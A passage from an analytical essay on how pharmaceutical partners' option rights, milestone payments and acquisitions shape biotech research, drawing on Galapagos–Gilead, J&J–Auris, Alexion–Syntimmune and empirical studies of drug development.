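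For most programmes, these rights were an option. Galapagos would choose and pay for its own research up to the end of Phase II. Gilead could then license a programme for $150 million, after which the two firms would share development costs equally and Gilead would pay royalties of 20% to 24% on its sales. Gilead could also propose two directors for Galapagos's board, and it accepted ten-year limits on buying more shares or trying to take Galapagos over.

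Galapagos kept the formal power to decide what to study, and it had far more money than ALZA or Repligen. Gilead's option could still affect those decisions, because a new project was worth less to Galapagos if Gilead might want it.

Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of passing Phase II. If it passes, its future profits are worth $1 billion outside Europe and $400 million in Europe. A firm with no partner would value it at 30% of $1.4 billion, or $420 million. If Gilead has the option and the drug passes, Galapagos gets the $150 million fee, royalties worth perhaps $350 million and the European profits. That comes to $900 million, and 30% of it is $270 million. (These are invented figures, and they leave out development costs, half of which Gilead would pay after taking its licence.)

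Gilead paid for this difference in advance with the $3.95 billion. But Galapagos kept that money whichever projects it chose, so the payment didn't make the next project more attractive. The loss would also vary between projects. A drug that would sell mainly in Europe, or that Gilead was unlikely to license, would lose little of its value to Galapagos. If the option steered Galapagos's own research, one would expect some drift towards such drugs.

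The option also limited what Galapagos could buy. In the example, a rival without a partner could bid up to $420 million for the drug, while Galapagos could not sensibly bid more than $270 million. This mattered more once Galapagos turned from inventing drugs to acquiring them.

### The drugs fail and Galapagos changes course

The three most advanced drugs had setbacks within two years. In August 2020 the FDA declined to approve filgotinib, an arthritis drug the two firms were already developing before the 2019 agreement. The regulator wanted more data on whether the drug harmed male fertility and had doubts about the higher dose. That December, Gilead stopped seeking US approval for arthritis and handed the European business to Galapagos. In October 2020 a drug for osteoarthritis failed in Phase II. In February 2021 the firms stopped two Phase III trials of ziritaxestat, a treatment for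 lung scarring, after an independent committee concluded that its benefits no longer justified its risks.

Galapagos appointed Paul Stoffels chief executive in 2022. It bought two small companies to enter CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take a patient's immune cells, engineer them to attack cancer and put them back. Later that year it dropped its research on fibrosis and kidney disease. By October 2024, Galapagos (2024) reported more than 20 programmes in cell therapy and small molecules (conventional drugs, often pills), four of them in clinical trials.

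In January 2025 Galapagos announced it would split in two. A new company would take the Gilead agreement and about €2.45 billion in cash, and would acquire promising drugs from other firms. The existing company would keep the cell therapies and about €500 million. Gilead agreed to waive its rights over the cell therapies in exchange for single-digit royalties on certain products. Galapagos also planned to stop its own small-molecule research and cut about 300 jobs, roughly 40% of its staff.

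The split never happened. In May 2025 the board began to reconsider it, citing market and regulatory developments. Galapagos looked for a buyer for the cell therapy business instead, but received no offer it considered viable. In November, Galapagos (2025) said it had completed its review of the business, and it still had €3.05 billion in cash and investments. The closure began in January 2026, and Galapagos (2026) expected it to cost between €125 million and €175 million in cash that year.

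Some of the research continued at another company. A Belgian startup, Armed Cell Therapeutics, took over the cell therapies in October 2026, as Gardner (2026) reported in *Belgian startup revives Galapagos CAR-T research*. Its chairman is Stoffels, who had led Galapagos into cell therapy.

Galapagos, now called Lakefront Biotherapeutics, joined Gilead in buying Ouro Medicines. Ouro's main drug, gamgertamig, directs a patient's immune cells against other cells involved in autoimmune disease. Galapagos was to pay $837.5 million upfront, take on nearly all of Ouro's operations and keep its employees. It would also pay for development until the large trials needed for approval, which the two firms would fund equally. Under the terms Galapagos (2026) set out in March, Gilead would have the right to sell the drug everywhere except Greater China and pay Galapagos royalties of 20% to 23%. Gilead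 Sciences and Lakefront's *Gilead Sciences en Lakefront ronden de overname van Ouro Medicines af* (2026) announced on 4 June that the purchase was complete.

The same package amended the 2019 agreement. According to Galapagos (2026), the company could now spend up to $500 million on deals that Gilead's rights would not cover, of which up to $150 million could go towards buying back its own shares.

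### What Gilead's rights changed, and what they didn't

Gilead's rights did not cause the failures of 2020 and 2021. The osteoarthritis drug didn't work well enough, ziritaxestat's benefits didn't justify its risks, and the FDA was not satisfied with the data on filgotinib. Gilead abandoned the US application for filgotinib only after the FDA had turned it down. A company that loses its three leading drugs in six months will usually change its research plans, whether or not it has a partner. These losses are probably enough to explain why Galapagos replaced its chief executive and left fibrosis.

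Galapagos's move into CAR-T is harder to explain. Gilead already owned Kite, a leading CAR-T company, and in 2022 it formed another CAR-T alliance with Arcellx. BioWorld's *Gilead brings Arcellx fully under the fold* reported in 2026 that Gilead was buying Arcellx for up to $7.8 billion. So Galapagos may have moved towards products that Gilead had little need to license, as the economics of the option would suggest. But there is no evidence that anyone at Galapagos reasoned this way, and many companies without such a partner were entering CAR-T at the time. Gilead's own products could also explain why it was willing to waive its rights, though it may just have wanted to help the split go through.

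The closure seems to reflect the cell therapies' weak commercial prospects. Galapagos had €3.05 billion, and Gilead had shown it was willing to give up its claim, yet no acceptable buyer came forward. Gilead's rights could have affected the decision indirectly, because the planned split would have given about five-sixths of the money to the company those rights would still cover. The board might equally have thought that buying other firms' drugs was a better use of the money.

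The case of GLPG3667, a pill for autoimmune diseases, shows the rights themselves more clearly. Gilead temporarily waived certain rights so that Galapagos could find an outside partner for the drug (Galapagos, 2025). When Galapagos released trial results in December 2025, it was considering further development in dermatomyositis, a disease of the muscles and skin. In November 2026 Lakefront Biotherapeutics (2026) dropped the drug after reviewing the competition and market size and holding extensive talks with possible partners.

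Gilead therefore could have obstructed a deal but chose not to. A temporary waiver may still have discouraged some of the companies Galapagos approached, since a new partner would want to know who would hold the rights in ten years. Neither company has said whether this came up in the talks.

The Ouro purchase is the best evidence that Gilead's rights influenced where the research money went. Galapagos put $837.5 million into a company whose main drug Gilead will sell, and expected to spend another €60 million to €75 million on it during 2026. Gilead can also pay $75 million for half of the profits from each of Ouro's three preclinical programmes, once there is clinical evidence that the programme's drug works. Galapagos's chief financial officer described the $500 million allowance as "increased flexibility", which implies that the company had less before. If Galapagos had bought a drug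 on its own under the 2019 terms, it would have paid the whole price, and Gilead could later have licensed the drug outside Europe. Buying jointly with Gilead avoided much of that problem.

Even so, nobody outside the two companies knows what Galapagos would have bought if it had been free to choose. Gamgertamig may have been the best drug available, and Gilead's share of the cost may have made it affordable. The $500 million is also only about a fifth of the cash Lakefront expects to have at the end of 2026. If Lakefront spends the full $150 million buying back its own shares, $350 million will be left for independent deals.

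The case also suggests that having money isn't always enough for a lab to buy back rights from its partner. Galapagos had billions of euros throughout, but it operated under the 2019 terms for almost seven years before it obtained even this partial release. Gilead may have valued the rights at more than Galapagos would have paid, or Galapagos may have seen little point in buying them back while it had few promising drugs for them to cover.

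Gilead paid €140.59 a share in 2019, but Lakefront bought back 1.99 million shares in 2026 at an average of €25.19. At that price the company is worth less than €1.7 billion, although it expects to end the year with at least €2 billion in cash and investments. Shareholders evidently expect some of that money to be wasted or to benefit somebody else. Gilead's claim on successful drugs could be part of the reason, but so could seven years of disappointing research, and we can't tell from the share price alone how much each contributed.

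### How far this amounts to steering

Drug companies' power to steer a biotech's research is well documented. Most partners could decide what happened to the drug they had licensed, and a few, such as Ciba-Geigy, had control well beyond it. There is much less evidence that partners actually redirected research. Ciba-Geigy tried to and met resistance. Lilly withdrew its money, but Lerner and Merges don't say what Repligen's scientists worked on afterwards. Gilead waived its rights at least twice when they might have blocked something.

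Most of the visible effects are on the deals a lab could make with other firms. ALZA needed Ciba-Geigy's consent to form another alliance. Galapagos needed a waiver to look for a partner for GLPG3667, and an amendment before it could buy drugs free of Gilead's claim. Such restrictions can change a lab's research over time by affecting which projects it can fund. Ouro is probably an example, though I would give it more weight if Galapagos had published which companies it considered and turned down.

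## Do milestone payments distort research?

Milestone payments can distort research, but the evidence that they do so in drug alliances is mostly indirect. How much they distort it depends on which event triggers the payment, how large the payment is and who decides whether to go ahead.

### What milestones are for

Paying in stages shifts some of the risk of failure from the partner to the lab. In return, the lab can ask for a higher total price than anyone would pay upfront. Investors in AI labs have also used conditional instalments.

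A lab's willingness to accept milestone payments can reveal how confident it is in its drug, which it usually knows better than the partner does. A lab with doubts will want its money at signature, while a confident lab may accept a larger sum later. The Delaware court opinion *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (Will, 2024) makes a similar point about company sellers, who may refuse conditional payments unless they strongly believe in the business.

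Milestone payments work only if the event that triggers them is a good sign of progress. The start of a trial is a rather poor sign, because a lab can start a trial of a bad drug. Partners often agree to pay for it anyway, partly because labs need cash early.

### A trial that should not start

Suppose a Phase II trial costs $30 million and has a 5% chance of producing a drug worth $400 million. The expected value is $20 million, so the trial loses $10 million on average. The lab pays $2 million of the cost and the partner pays the rest. If the contract also gives the lab $15 million when the trial starts, the lab gains $13 million by starting it, and would gain just as much if the drug had no chance of succeeding. The partner spends $43 million in total on a trial with an expected value of $20 million.

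A partner that knew the odds and controlled the decision would refuse to proceed. The risk of distortion is greatest when the lab runs the trials or the partner has to rely on the lab's interpretation of the early data.

Now suppose the contract pays the $15 million only if the trial succeeds. At 5% odds the payment is worth $0.75 million on average, which is less than the lab's $2 million cost, so the lab drops the trial. But it would also drop a trial with a 10% chance of success, even though that trial would be worth $40 million on average and should go ahead. A larger payment solves this problem, but too large a payment brings the original one back.

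The table gives the lowest chance of success at which each side would want to run the trial, assuming the partner keeps all of the drug's value except the milestone. The trial is worth running for the two firms together if the chance of success is above 7.5%.

| Milestone payment | Lab wants the trial if the chance is above | Partner wants the trial if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million at the start | 0% | 10.8% |
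| $15 million on success | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| $26.7 million on success | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| $100 million on success | 2.0% | 9.3% |
| $300 million on success | 0.7% | 28.0% |

The $26.7 million payment works because the lab bears one-fifteenth of the cost and receives one-fifteenth of the value. But a lab used to collecting $15 million at the start may demand $300 million on success, which is worth the same on average if the chance of success is 5%. For that payment, the lab would want to run almost any trial, and the partner would refuse most of them. Moving a payment to a later result therefore helps only if the lab's share of the value roughly matches its share of the cost.

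The same milestone can lead to too many trials or too few, depending on who decides whether to run them. If the partner owes $15 million when a trial starts and controls the decision, it will turn down a trial with a 9% chance of success, even though the trial is worth $6 million more than it costs.

A fixed payment also discourages research with a low chance of success, because it doesn't grow with the value of the discovery. Suppose the lab can test one of two drugs, each in a $30 million trial. The first has a 15% chance of being worth $220 million, and the second has a 3% chance of being worth $2 billion. After the cost of the trial, the first is worth $3 million on average and the second $30 million. If the partner pays $26.7 million on success, the lab expects to collect $4 million from the first and $0.8 million from the second. It will choose the first, and it wouldn't run the second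 trial even if that were the only one available. A royalty would reduce this bias because it rises with sales, but the lab might wait more than ten years for it.

Milestones also discourage work that triggers no payment, such as the invented lab's research on nerve cells, and deadlines make this worse. A month spent on nerve cells might normally delay the antibody by a month, but just before a deadline it could make the lab lose the entire milestone payment.

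### Young firms and weak cancer drugs

Small firms seem to push weak drugs forward. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drug candidates that public companies took into trials between 1990 and 2002. Young firms, defined as those with revenue of no more than $30 million, moved 61.4% of their drugs from Phase I to Phase II within two years, compared with 45.3% for mature firms.

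The young firms' drugs then did worse. On average, tumours shrank in about 6% of patients in their Phase II trials, compared with 12% in the mature firms' trials. Among drugs that had reached Phase II within two years, 13.6% of the young firms' drugs entered Phase III within the next three years, compared with 34.9% of the mature firms' drugs. The difference in tumour response was not statistically significant in the simplest comparison, but the difference in progress to Phase III was.

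The young firms with the most cash had the worst record:

| | Mature firms | Young firms with less than $30 million in cash | Young firms with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Reached Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Of those, reached Phase III within three more years | 34.9% | 25.0% | 3.2% |

Guedj and Scharfstein blame managers' reluctance to drop their only product. If a firm has one drug and the drug fails, its managers may lose their jobs or have to start again in a field they know less well. In their model, managers go ahead when

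p × X − I + b ≥ A

where p is the chance of success, X the value of success, I the cost of the trial and A what the firm could get for the drug if it stopped. The remaining term, b, is what the managers personally gain from continuing. In the worked example, if the abandoned drug is worth nothing, a personal benefit of $10 million is enough to make managers start the bad trial without any milestone.

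Guedj and Scharfstein found little support for another possible explanation, that young firms were rationally gambling on bigger payoffs. The young firms' drugs were not significantly more novel, and the few that reached the market sold less, averaging $108 million in the third year after launch compared with $204 million for mature firms' drugs. The young firms' average covers only seven drugs, however.

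We can't tell from Guedj and Scharfstein's study whether milestone payments led young firms to advance more weak drugs, because it did not compare contracts that paid for starting Phase II with contracts that didn't. A partner was involved in 62.5% of the young firms' drugs at Phase I, and these drugs advanced at about the same rate as the others. Milestones may have had no effect, or they may have pushed weak drugs forward while partners screened out a similar number.

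The figures on cash are weak evidence against milestones as the main cause. A lab short of money should be keenest to collect a payment, yet the richer young firms advanced the most drugs. The poorer firms may have been unable to afford their share of a trial, though. A shortage of money could also explain some of the failures to reach Phase III, because Guedj and Scharfstein count a firm with $30 million as rich and cite an average cost of $86 million for a Phase III trial. It would not explain why the richer young firms' drugs shrank fewer tumours.

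### Longer grants and later rewards

Better evidence on timing comes from academic science. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American biologists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically gives a grant for a defined project lasting three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails may struggle to renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit, appoints scientists for about five years and lets them change direction. It usually renews the appointment at least once, and scientists it drops get two more years of funding while they look for other support.

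The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on grants such as the NIH's. After excluding people with no good match, Azoulay and colleagues had 69 HHMI scientists and 348 others. They gave more weight to comparison scientists who most resembled the HHMI scientists before appointment, then compared how each group's output changed.

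Appointment as an HHMI investigator was associated with 39% more papers and nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1%. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that ranked below anything they had written before their appointment. They moved further from their old subjects, with about 10% less overlap between the keywords of their earlier and later papers. The difference in output appeared only after four or five years, so a funder that judged them after three would have seen little benefit.

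HHMI did not choose these scientists at random, and its committees may have spotted promise that publication records don't show. It also gave them generous budgets, and they produced no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. Talent and money don't explain the increase in failures as easily. The study is therefore more convincing evidence that the scientists took greater risks than of how much more they achieved.

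Some scientists take those risks on a short grant anyway. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop one of the three projects in his application, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it, which a commercial partner might have called "project substitution." Capecchi later wrote that NIH would have ended his funding abruptly if he hadn't produced strong data in time. In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

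Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning people to different pay schemes. Participants ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a reasonably profitable recipe for the business district. The school was the best location but needed a very different recipe, so people who tried selling there would probably lose money at first.

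| Pay scheme | Choices of a new location in rounds 1–10 | People at the best location in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Half the profits from rounds 11–20 | 82% | 80% |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profits from all rounds | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profits from rounds 11–20, but the game ends after round 10 if early profits are too low | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 59% | 65% |

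Paying for late results worked best, and the threat of ending the game early removed most of the benefit. Compensating people for an early end seems to have restored some of it. However, the last two figures in the right-hand column leave out people whose games ended early. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location at round 10, the difference between the groups with and without compensation was no longer statistically significant.

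They also designed the game so that exploring was worthwhile and players could pass the early test without it. Some drug research resembles this, but in other projects the obvious approach is the best one. Huang (2025) registered a repeat of the experiment in China and the United States, titled *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

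In the cancer study, by contrast, the firms with the most freedom to fail wasted it on weak drugs. The results probably differ because an HHMI scientist can drop a failing idea and use the same funding for another, whereas the manager of a one-drug firm may have nothing else to work on. If all of a lab's milestones depend on one named drug, its managers are in a similar position and have good reason to continue developing that drug even if it is failing.

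### Johnson & Johnson and the Auris robots

Milestones can also distort the decisions of the company that has to pay them. The most detailed record comes from litigation over Johnson & Johnson's (J&J) purchase of Auris Health, a developer of surgical robots. Unlike a partner in an alliance, J&J owned Auris outright from April 2019, and the former shareholders had only a claim to future payments.

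J&J paid $3.4 billion for Auris at closing and promised up to $2.35 billion more for ten milestones, eight regulatory and two based on sales. At signing, the milestones for Auris's newer robot, iPlatform, rewarded work Auris already intended to do, because it had negotiated them to fit its plan of starting with simple operations. J&J had first proposed clearance for "general surgery", which would have required Auris to prove the robot on the most complex procedures. Under the final contract, J&J would instead pay $400 million for clearance of one upper and one lower abdominal procedure by the end of 2021.

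But J&J was also developing a rival robot, Verb, which was years behind schedule. According to Will, J&J's robotics budget could not cover developing both. Four days after the purchase closed, a J&J executive drafted a plan for what became Project Manhattan, in which surgeons tried both robots on seven procedures. iPlatform's engineers largely suspended their development plan to patch a months-old prototype so it could compete.

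iPlatform won, but J&J then added Verb's hardware and more than 200 of its employees to the project. Within a year, every engineer on Auris's original clinical engineering team for iPlatform had left.

J&J's chief executive asked why the combined robot appeared to be worth less than the two separate ones. The head of its device business replied that the valuation improved "when you consider what will also happen with contingent payment". Will concluded that J&J saw the delays as beneficial because it could avoid the milestone payments. In April 2020 J&J wrote down the value of those payments, which added $983.6 million to its reported profit. Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026) notes that the robots reached none of the milestones.

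J&J argued that the contract let it use the robots in whatever way suited its wider strategy, and that iPlatform's technical problems had caused the delays. Will rejected both defences and awarded more than $1 billion, including interest. She also found that J&J had committed fraud over a milestone for Auris's other robot, Monarch. J&J had described this milestone as almost certain without disclosing that a patient had died in a study of the catheter the milestone required.

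On 12 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the decision, including the fraud finding, but reversed Will's ruling on the $400 million milestone. That milestone specified 510(k) clearance, which the FDA gives to devices similar to one already on sale. In 2019 the FDA closed that route to new surgical robots but left a different one open. Will had ruled that J&J had an implied duty to pursue the other route. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the Supreme Court held that the parties could have foreseen the change and provided for it, so the court would not add the duty for them.

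That part accounted for about $300 million of the original award, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The court upheld the rest largely because J&J had promised to give iPlatform the effort it usually gave a "priority medical device". LeGrow held that this wording prevented J&J from giving the milestones lower priority whenever they conflicted with its other business interests. The trial court entered a final judgment of about $811 million on 26 January, according to the former shareholders' law firm, Selendy Gay (2026).

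J&J might have merged the robots even if it had owed nothing, since developing two was very expensive. An internal review described Project Manhattan as a financial necessity. Still, the emails show an executive treating avoided milestone payments as an advantage of a research plan, as the worked example predicts. A partner in an alliance would have the same incentive but usually less power to act on it, because the lab would still employ its own engineers and might regain the rights if the partner lost interest. Auris's former shareholders could only sue, and the judgment came almost seven years after the sale.

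## Do partners abandon promising research, and why?

Partners sometimes abandon promising research. In one well-documented case, a judge traced the decision to a cost-cutting target that had nothing to do with the drug. But drug companies don't generally seem to treat outsiders' drugs worse than their own, and one large study found that they were slower to drop outsiders' drugs. Partners are probably more likely to abandon a drug that would compete with something they already sell.

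### Four reasons for stopping

A partner may stop a project because the drug failed, the project no longer fits the partner's strategy, the drug threatens one of the partner's own products, or money has run out. Another owner should not want a drug that failed, but might sensibly continue the project in the other cases.

Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2009), in *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, use a simple rule that can cover all four reasons. A firm takes a drug into human trials if

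p × V > D

where p is the chance of success, V is the additional revenue the firm expects if the drug reaches the market, and D is the additional cost of the trials. The firm therefore needs a chance of success above D/V. Because V includes only additional revenue, sales that the new drug would take from the firm's existing products don't count.

The table applies the rule to the invented lab's antibody, with made-up figures.

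| The partner's situation | Chance of success | Additional revenue | Cost | Chance needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 20% | $1 billion | $150 million | 15% | Continue |
| Early results are poor | 10% | $1 billion | $150 million | 15% | Stop |
| The partner has closed its inflammation business and would have to sell through another company | 20% | $600 million | $150 million | 25% | Stop |
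| Half the sales would come from the partner's own drug | 20% | $500 million | $150 million | 30% | Stop |
| Cash is short, and continuing means giving up another project worth $150 million | 20% | $1 billion | $300 million | 30% | Stop |

In the last three cases, the antibody is as good as before. A company with cash, a sales force and no competing product would keep developing it.

It is hard to say how often each reason applies. Harrison (2016), in *Phase II and phase III failures*, collected the reasons companies gave for drugs that failed between 2013 and 2015. About three quarters of these reasons were poor efficacy or safety, and most of the rest were strategic or commercial. These figures are a decade old and cover only the later trials. Industry executives told Arora and colleagues that commercial considerations matter most early in development, so a count of late failures probably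 understates their role.

A company also chooses which reason to announce. Most decisions have several causes, and disappointing data is easier to explain to a lab or to shareholders than a need to spend the money elsewhere. I would therefore treat the share of business reasons in any count of announced reasons as a minimum.

### Do partners neglect drugs from outside?

Biotechnology firms sometimes complain that drug companies put less effort into licensed drugs than into their own. Drug companies have an economic reason to do this. If the partner in the table must pass 10% of the $1 billion to the lab, it needs a 16.7% chance of success instead of 15%. It should therefore drop a few licensed drugs that it would have kept if it had invented them.

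For a 2005 doctoral thesis, *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance*, Guedj followed 4,057 drug candidates that 40 large drug companies sponsored between 1984 and 2001. The companies developed 447 of them in alliances with the smaller firms that had discovered them. After adjusting for differences between projects and between firms, he found that the companies continued alliance projects more readily than their own. The alliance projects were also less likely to succeed.

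This counts against the simple explanation that partners neglect outsiders' drugs. A partner that held those drugs to a tougher standard would continue fewer of them, and the ones it continued should do better than its own drugs. Guedj's results suggest that, if anything, partners were too willing to continue outsiders' drugs.

Guedj suggests that the contracts cause this. When a company's circumstances change, it can cancel its own project at an internal meeting, but an alliance contract is harder to adapt. He also found that investment in alliance projects depended less on the company's cash flow and other projects than investment in its own projects did. So when money was short, companies seem to have cut their own research more. This may somewhat reassure labs that worry about a partner's changing budget.

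However, a partner that owes the lab a reasonable effort might continue a project without working hard on it, running a trial slowly and cheaply. Guedj would count that project as continued, and its low chance of success would fit his results. So his findings are stronger evidence against early abandonment than against half-hearted development.

Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2003), in *Productivity in Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology R&D*, looked at success directly and reached a more favourable conclusion. They estimated what affected a drug's chance of completing each phase, using data on more than 1,900 compounds that over 900 firms were developing in the United States between 1988 and 2000. Drugs in alliances tended to do better in Phases II and III, particularly if the licensee was a large firm. Large firms had higher success rates with licensed drugs than with their own, and the study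 found no sign that these firms put less effort into licensed drugs.

One likely reason is experience. A firm's experience made a large difference in the larger trials that test whether a drug works, although each additional drug it had worked on helped less. Experience made little difference in Phase I trials, which are fairly simple. A small lab running its first Phase III trial therefore has a lot to gain from an experienced partner.

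The two studies disagree about whether drugs developed in alliances succeed more often, and selection may explain why. Arora and colleagues point out that Danzon and colleagues included alliances signed as late as Phase III. Drug companies often sign marketing deals for drugs that already look successful, which would make alliances appear to improve the odds of success. Guedj counted only licences signed before Phase I, so his results avoid this problem.

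But Guedj compared the labs' drugs with the large companies' own drugs, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose a lab's drugs succeed 8% of the time whether or not it licenses them, and a large company's own drugs succeed 12% of the time. The licensed drugs will then fail more often than the company's own, even if the company treats them all alike.

Labs may also keep their best drugs and license the rest, which would be a more worrying form of selection. Economists call this a "lemons" problem, after the used-car market, where sellers know more about a car's faults than buyers do. Testing for it requires comparing licensed drugs with those that similar labs kept. Arora and colleagues did this with more than 3,000 projects that began between 1980 and 1994, adjusting for differences in how selectively firms start human trials. They found that compounds licensed during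 preclinical testing were as likely to succeed as the licensor's own, and that established drug companies were better at developing drugs than new biotechnology firms. That difference in ability could explain at least part of the gap Guedj found.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that partners often neglect promising drugs. If partners often dropped good licensed drugs for business reasons, alliance drugs should have completed fewer trials in Danzon and colleagues' data, unless late marketing deals hid the effect. But averages over hundreds of drugs can't rule out that a few partners had a strong reason to stop a particular drug.

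### Drugs that would compete with the partner's own

A partner's strongest reason to abandon promising research is an existing product that still earns a lot of money. In *The Organization of Innovation*, Jungbauer, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied how such a product affects a drug company's choice between developing a new drug itself and handing the development to another firm.

Early decisions about a drug can determine what it competes with. For example, a company might test the same compound in early-stage or late-stage prostate cancer. If it already sells a drug for early-stage disease, it will prefer the late-stage trial. Another firm developing the compound under licence has much less reason to protect sales of the existing drug, which isn't part of the deal. As in the theory of incomplete contracts, the contract can't specify every choice in advance. Jungbauer and colleagues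 therefore expected companies to keep such work in-house.

They tested four predictions, using a dataset that UMass Amherst describes as covering more than 11,000 projects from 1989 to 2004. Companies were less likely to outsource a new drug if they already had a patented one in the same class. They were even less likely to do so if the existing drug had longer left on its patents or a larger market share. Among companies with such a drug, projects developed in-house changed direction less often than outsourced ones.

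The patent result is the most informative. A company with a drug in the same class might keep the work in-house simply because it already has relevant scientists and salespeople, but it is less obvious why that expertise should matter more when the patent has ten years left than when it has two. The number of changes in direction is weaker evidence, since an outside developer may change course because it has found a better use for the drug.

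In this study the drug company invented the new drug, whereas in a typical alliance the lab did, but the incentive still applies. A partner with a valuable patented drug has reason to steer the lab's drug away from the patients its own drug treats. A licence may give it too little control to do so, in which case its remaining option is to buy the lab.

A company may buy a lab's project only to end it. Suppose the company earns $1 billion from a drug with no competitor. If the lab launches a rival drug, the company will earn $550 million and the lab $300 million, because competition lowers prices. The lab should accept anything above $300 million for its drug, and the company would pay up to $450 million to keep it off the market. The company could instead develop the new drug and sell both. But if selling both adds only $100 million in revenue and the trials cost $150 million, the company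 will do better to stop the trials.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) used the term "killer acquisitions" for purchases made to shut down a potential competitor's project. They found that companies that bought a drug project were less likely to continue developing it if they already had a drug that treated the same kind of disease in the same way. The difference was larger when the buyer had few competitors and the patent on its existing drug had a long time left. They estimated that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, and such deals were disproportionately common just below the size at which companies must notify competition authorities.

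The estimate comes from a simple calculation, shown here in round numbers. If buyers continue 20% of the projects that don't overlap and 15% of those that do, the gap is what we would see if they killed a quarter of the overlapping projects and treated the rest like the others. If a quarter of all purchases involve an overlap, then about 6% of purchases look like killer acquisitions. This assumes that killing explains the whole gap. A buyer that knows the disease well may be better at recognizing a bad drug, or it may drop the weaker of two similar projects to avoid paying for the same work twice. These explanations don't easily account for why the patent's remaining life matters, but they could account for some of the gap.

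The estimate also doesn't measure how many useful drugs patients lost, because most of the projects would have failed anyway. If they had the average odds of FDA approval for drugs entering trials, ending a hundred of them would mean six or seven fewer approved drugs. And the prospect of selling to a large company helps labs raise money, so a ban on such purchases could prevent some projects from starting.

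Buying a lab gives a partner more power than licensing from it. A licence covers particular drugs and uses, so the lab can often start again with another molecule. A buyer also gets the scientists, the data and the backup compounds, and there is usually no separate lab left to which the rights could revert. Licences often include a diligence obligation as well, while a buyer owes the former shareholders only what it promised in the purchase agreement.

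The difference is smaller for the licensed drug itself, since an exclusive licensee with no enforceable duty to develop it can shelve it. Labs do sue over licences, sometimes for large sums. Law360's *Lilly Owes Nektar $1B If It Breached Rezpeg Deal, Jury Told* reports that a damages expert for the biotechnology firm Nektar testified that Eli Lilly could owe nearly $1 billion if the jury found it had breached a licence to develop an autoimmune drug jointly.

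### Alexion and Syntimmune's antibody

The most detailed account of a company abandoning a drug it had acquired comes from another Delaware case. In November 2018 Alexion, a US rare-disease company, bought the biotechnology firm Syntimmune. Syntimmune's main drug, an antibody that Alexion renamed ALXN1830, was meant for diseases in which a patient's own antibodies attack healthy cells. It helped the body clear those antibodies faster.

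*Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Zurn, 2024) describes how Alexion bought Syntimmune for $400 million at closing and up to $800 million more for eight milestones. Alexion had sole discretion over the business, but for seven years it had to use commercially reasonable efforts to reach the milestones. Alexion first proposed to measure these efforts by how it treated its own similar products. Syntimmune refused, and the final contract instead required the efforts "typically used by biopharmaceutical companies similar in size and scope" for comparable drugs.

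Much of the programme's drug supply was contaminated, and COVID-19 halted its trials in early 2020. That April, Alexion moved a large part of the programme's money to drugs that could help it keep a public promise of ten launches by 2023. When new supplies arrived in September, Alexion couldn't start the next trial because nobody had written the protocol, and dosing didn't begin until March 2021.

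By then at least four competitors were developing similar drugs, and Alexion expected to be fifth to market in one of its main diseases. It was still optimistic and was preparing two Phase II trials. In June, a competitor's results suggested that ALXN1830 might have an advantage because it didn't lower albumin, a blood protein. Alexion's head of research wrote that this was a reason to "continue moving forward aggressively".

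AstraZeneca bought Alexion in July 2021 and promised $500 million in recurring savings from the merger, which Alexion's managers had to find. Within three weeks they had paused one of the Phase II trials, shortly before its first patient was due. In September, early data from a trial in healthy volunteers showed that most people given repeated doses had developed antibodies against the drug. By the next day an executive had written that "the current view" was to stop development, although Alexion had seen the same reaction in earlier trials.

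Two other findings made the drug look riskier. A monkey died in a toxicology study, but by mid-November Alexion had established that the death didn't indicate a safety problem. The drug was also building up in volunteers' blood, and nobody knew why. An AstraZeneca immunologist was not very concerned about the antibodies, and an outside expert advised that there was enough evidence to resume the trial. The development team wanted to continue, but Alexion cut its estimate of the drug's chance of success in one disease from 30% to 10%. In December, senior managers ended the programme, citing the trial data.

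Under the rule p × V > D, such a cut is enough to make a project no longer worth funding. But Alexion's witnesses disagreed about how it calculated the figure, and Zurn gave the figure little weight because it was a subjective "black box". Anyone classifying abandoned projects by their announced reasons would probably have recorded ALXN1830 as a scientific failure.

Zurn found that little of importance had changed between June and December except that the drug needed another trial, which would take about six months. She concluded that AstraZeneca's pursuit of savings had influenced or driven the decision. She did not accept the shareholders' stronger claim that Alexion had made a final decision in September and then built a paper trail to disguise it. Managers under pressure to cut costs may have sincerely come to see familiar data as alarming, but the result for the lab is much the same.

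### How much effort the court required

To decide what Alexion owed, Zurn asked what a typical company of its size would have done with a similar drug in the same circumstances. She considered comparing Alexion directly with its competitors, but none was in quite the same position. She still treated their behaviour as evidence, and all of them had kept developing their drugs.

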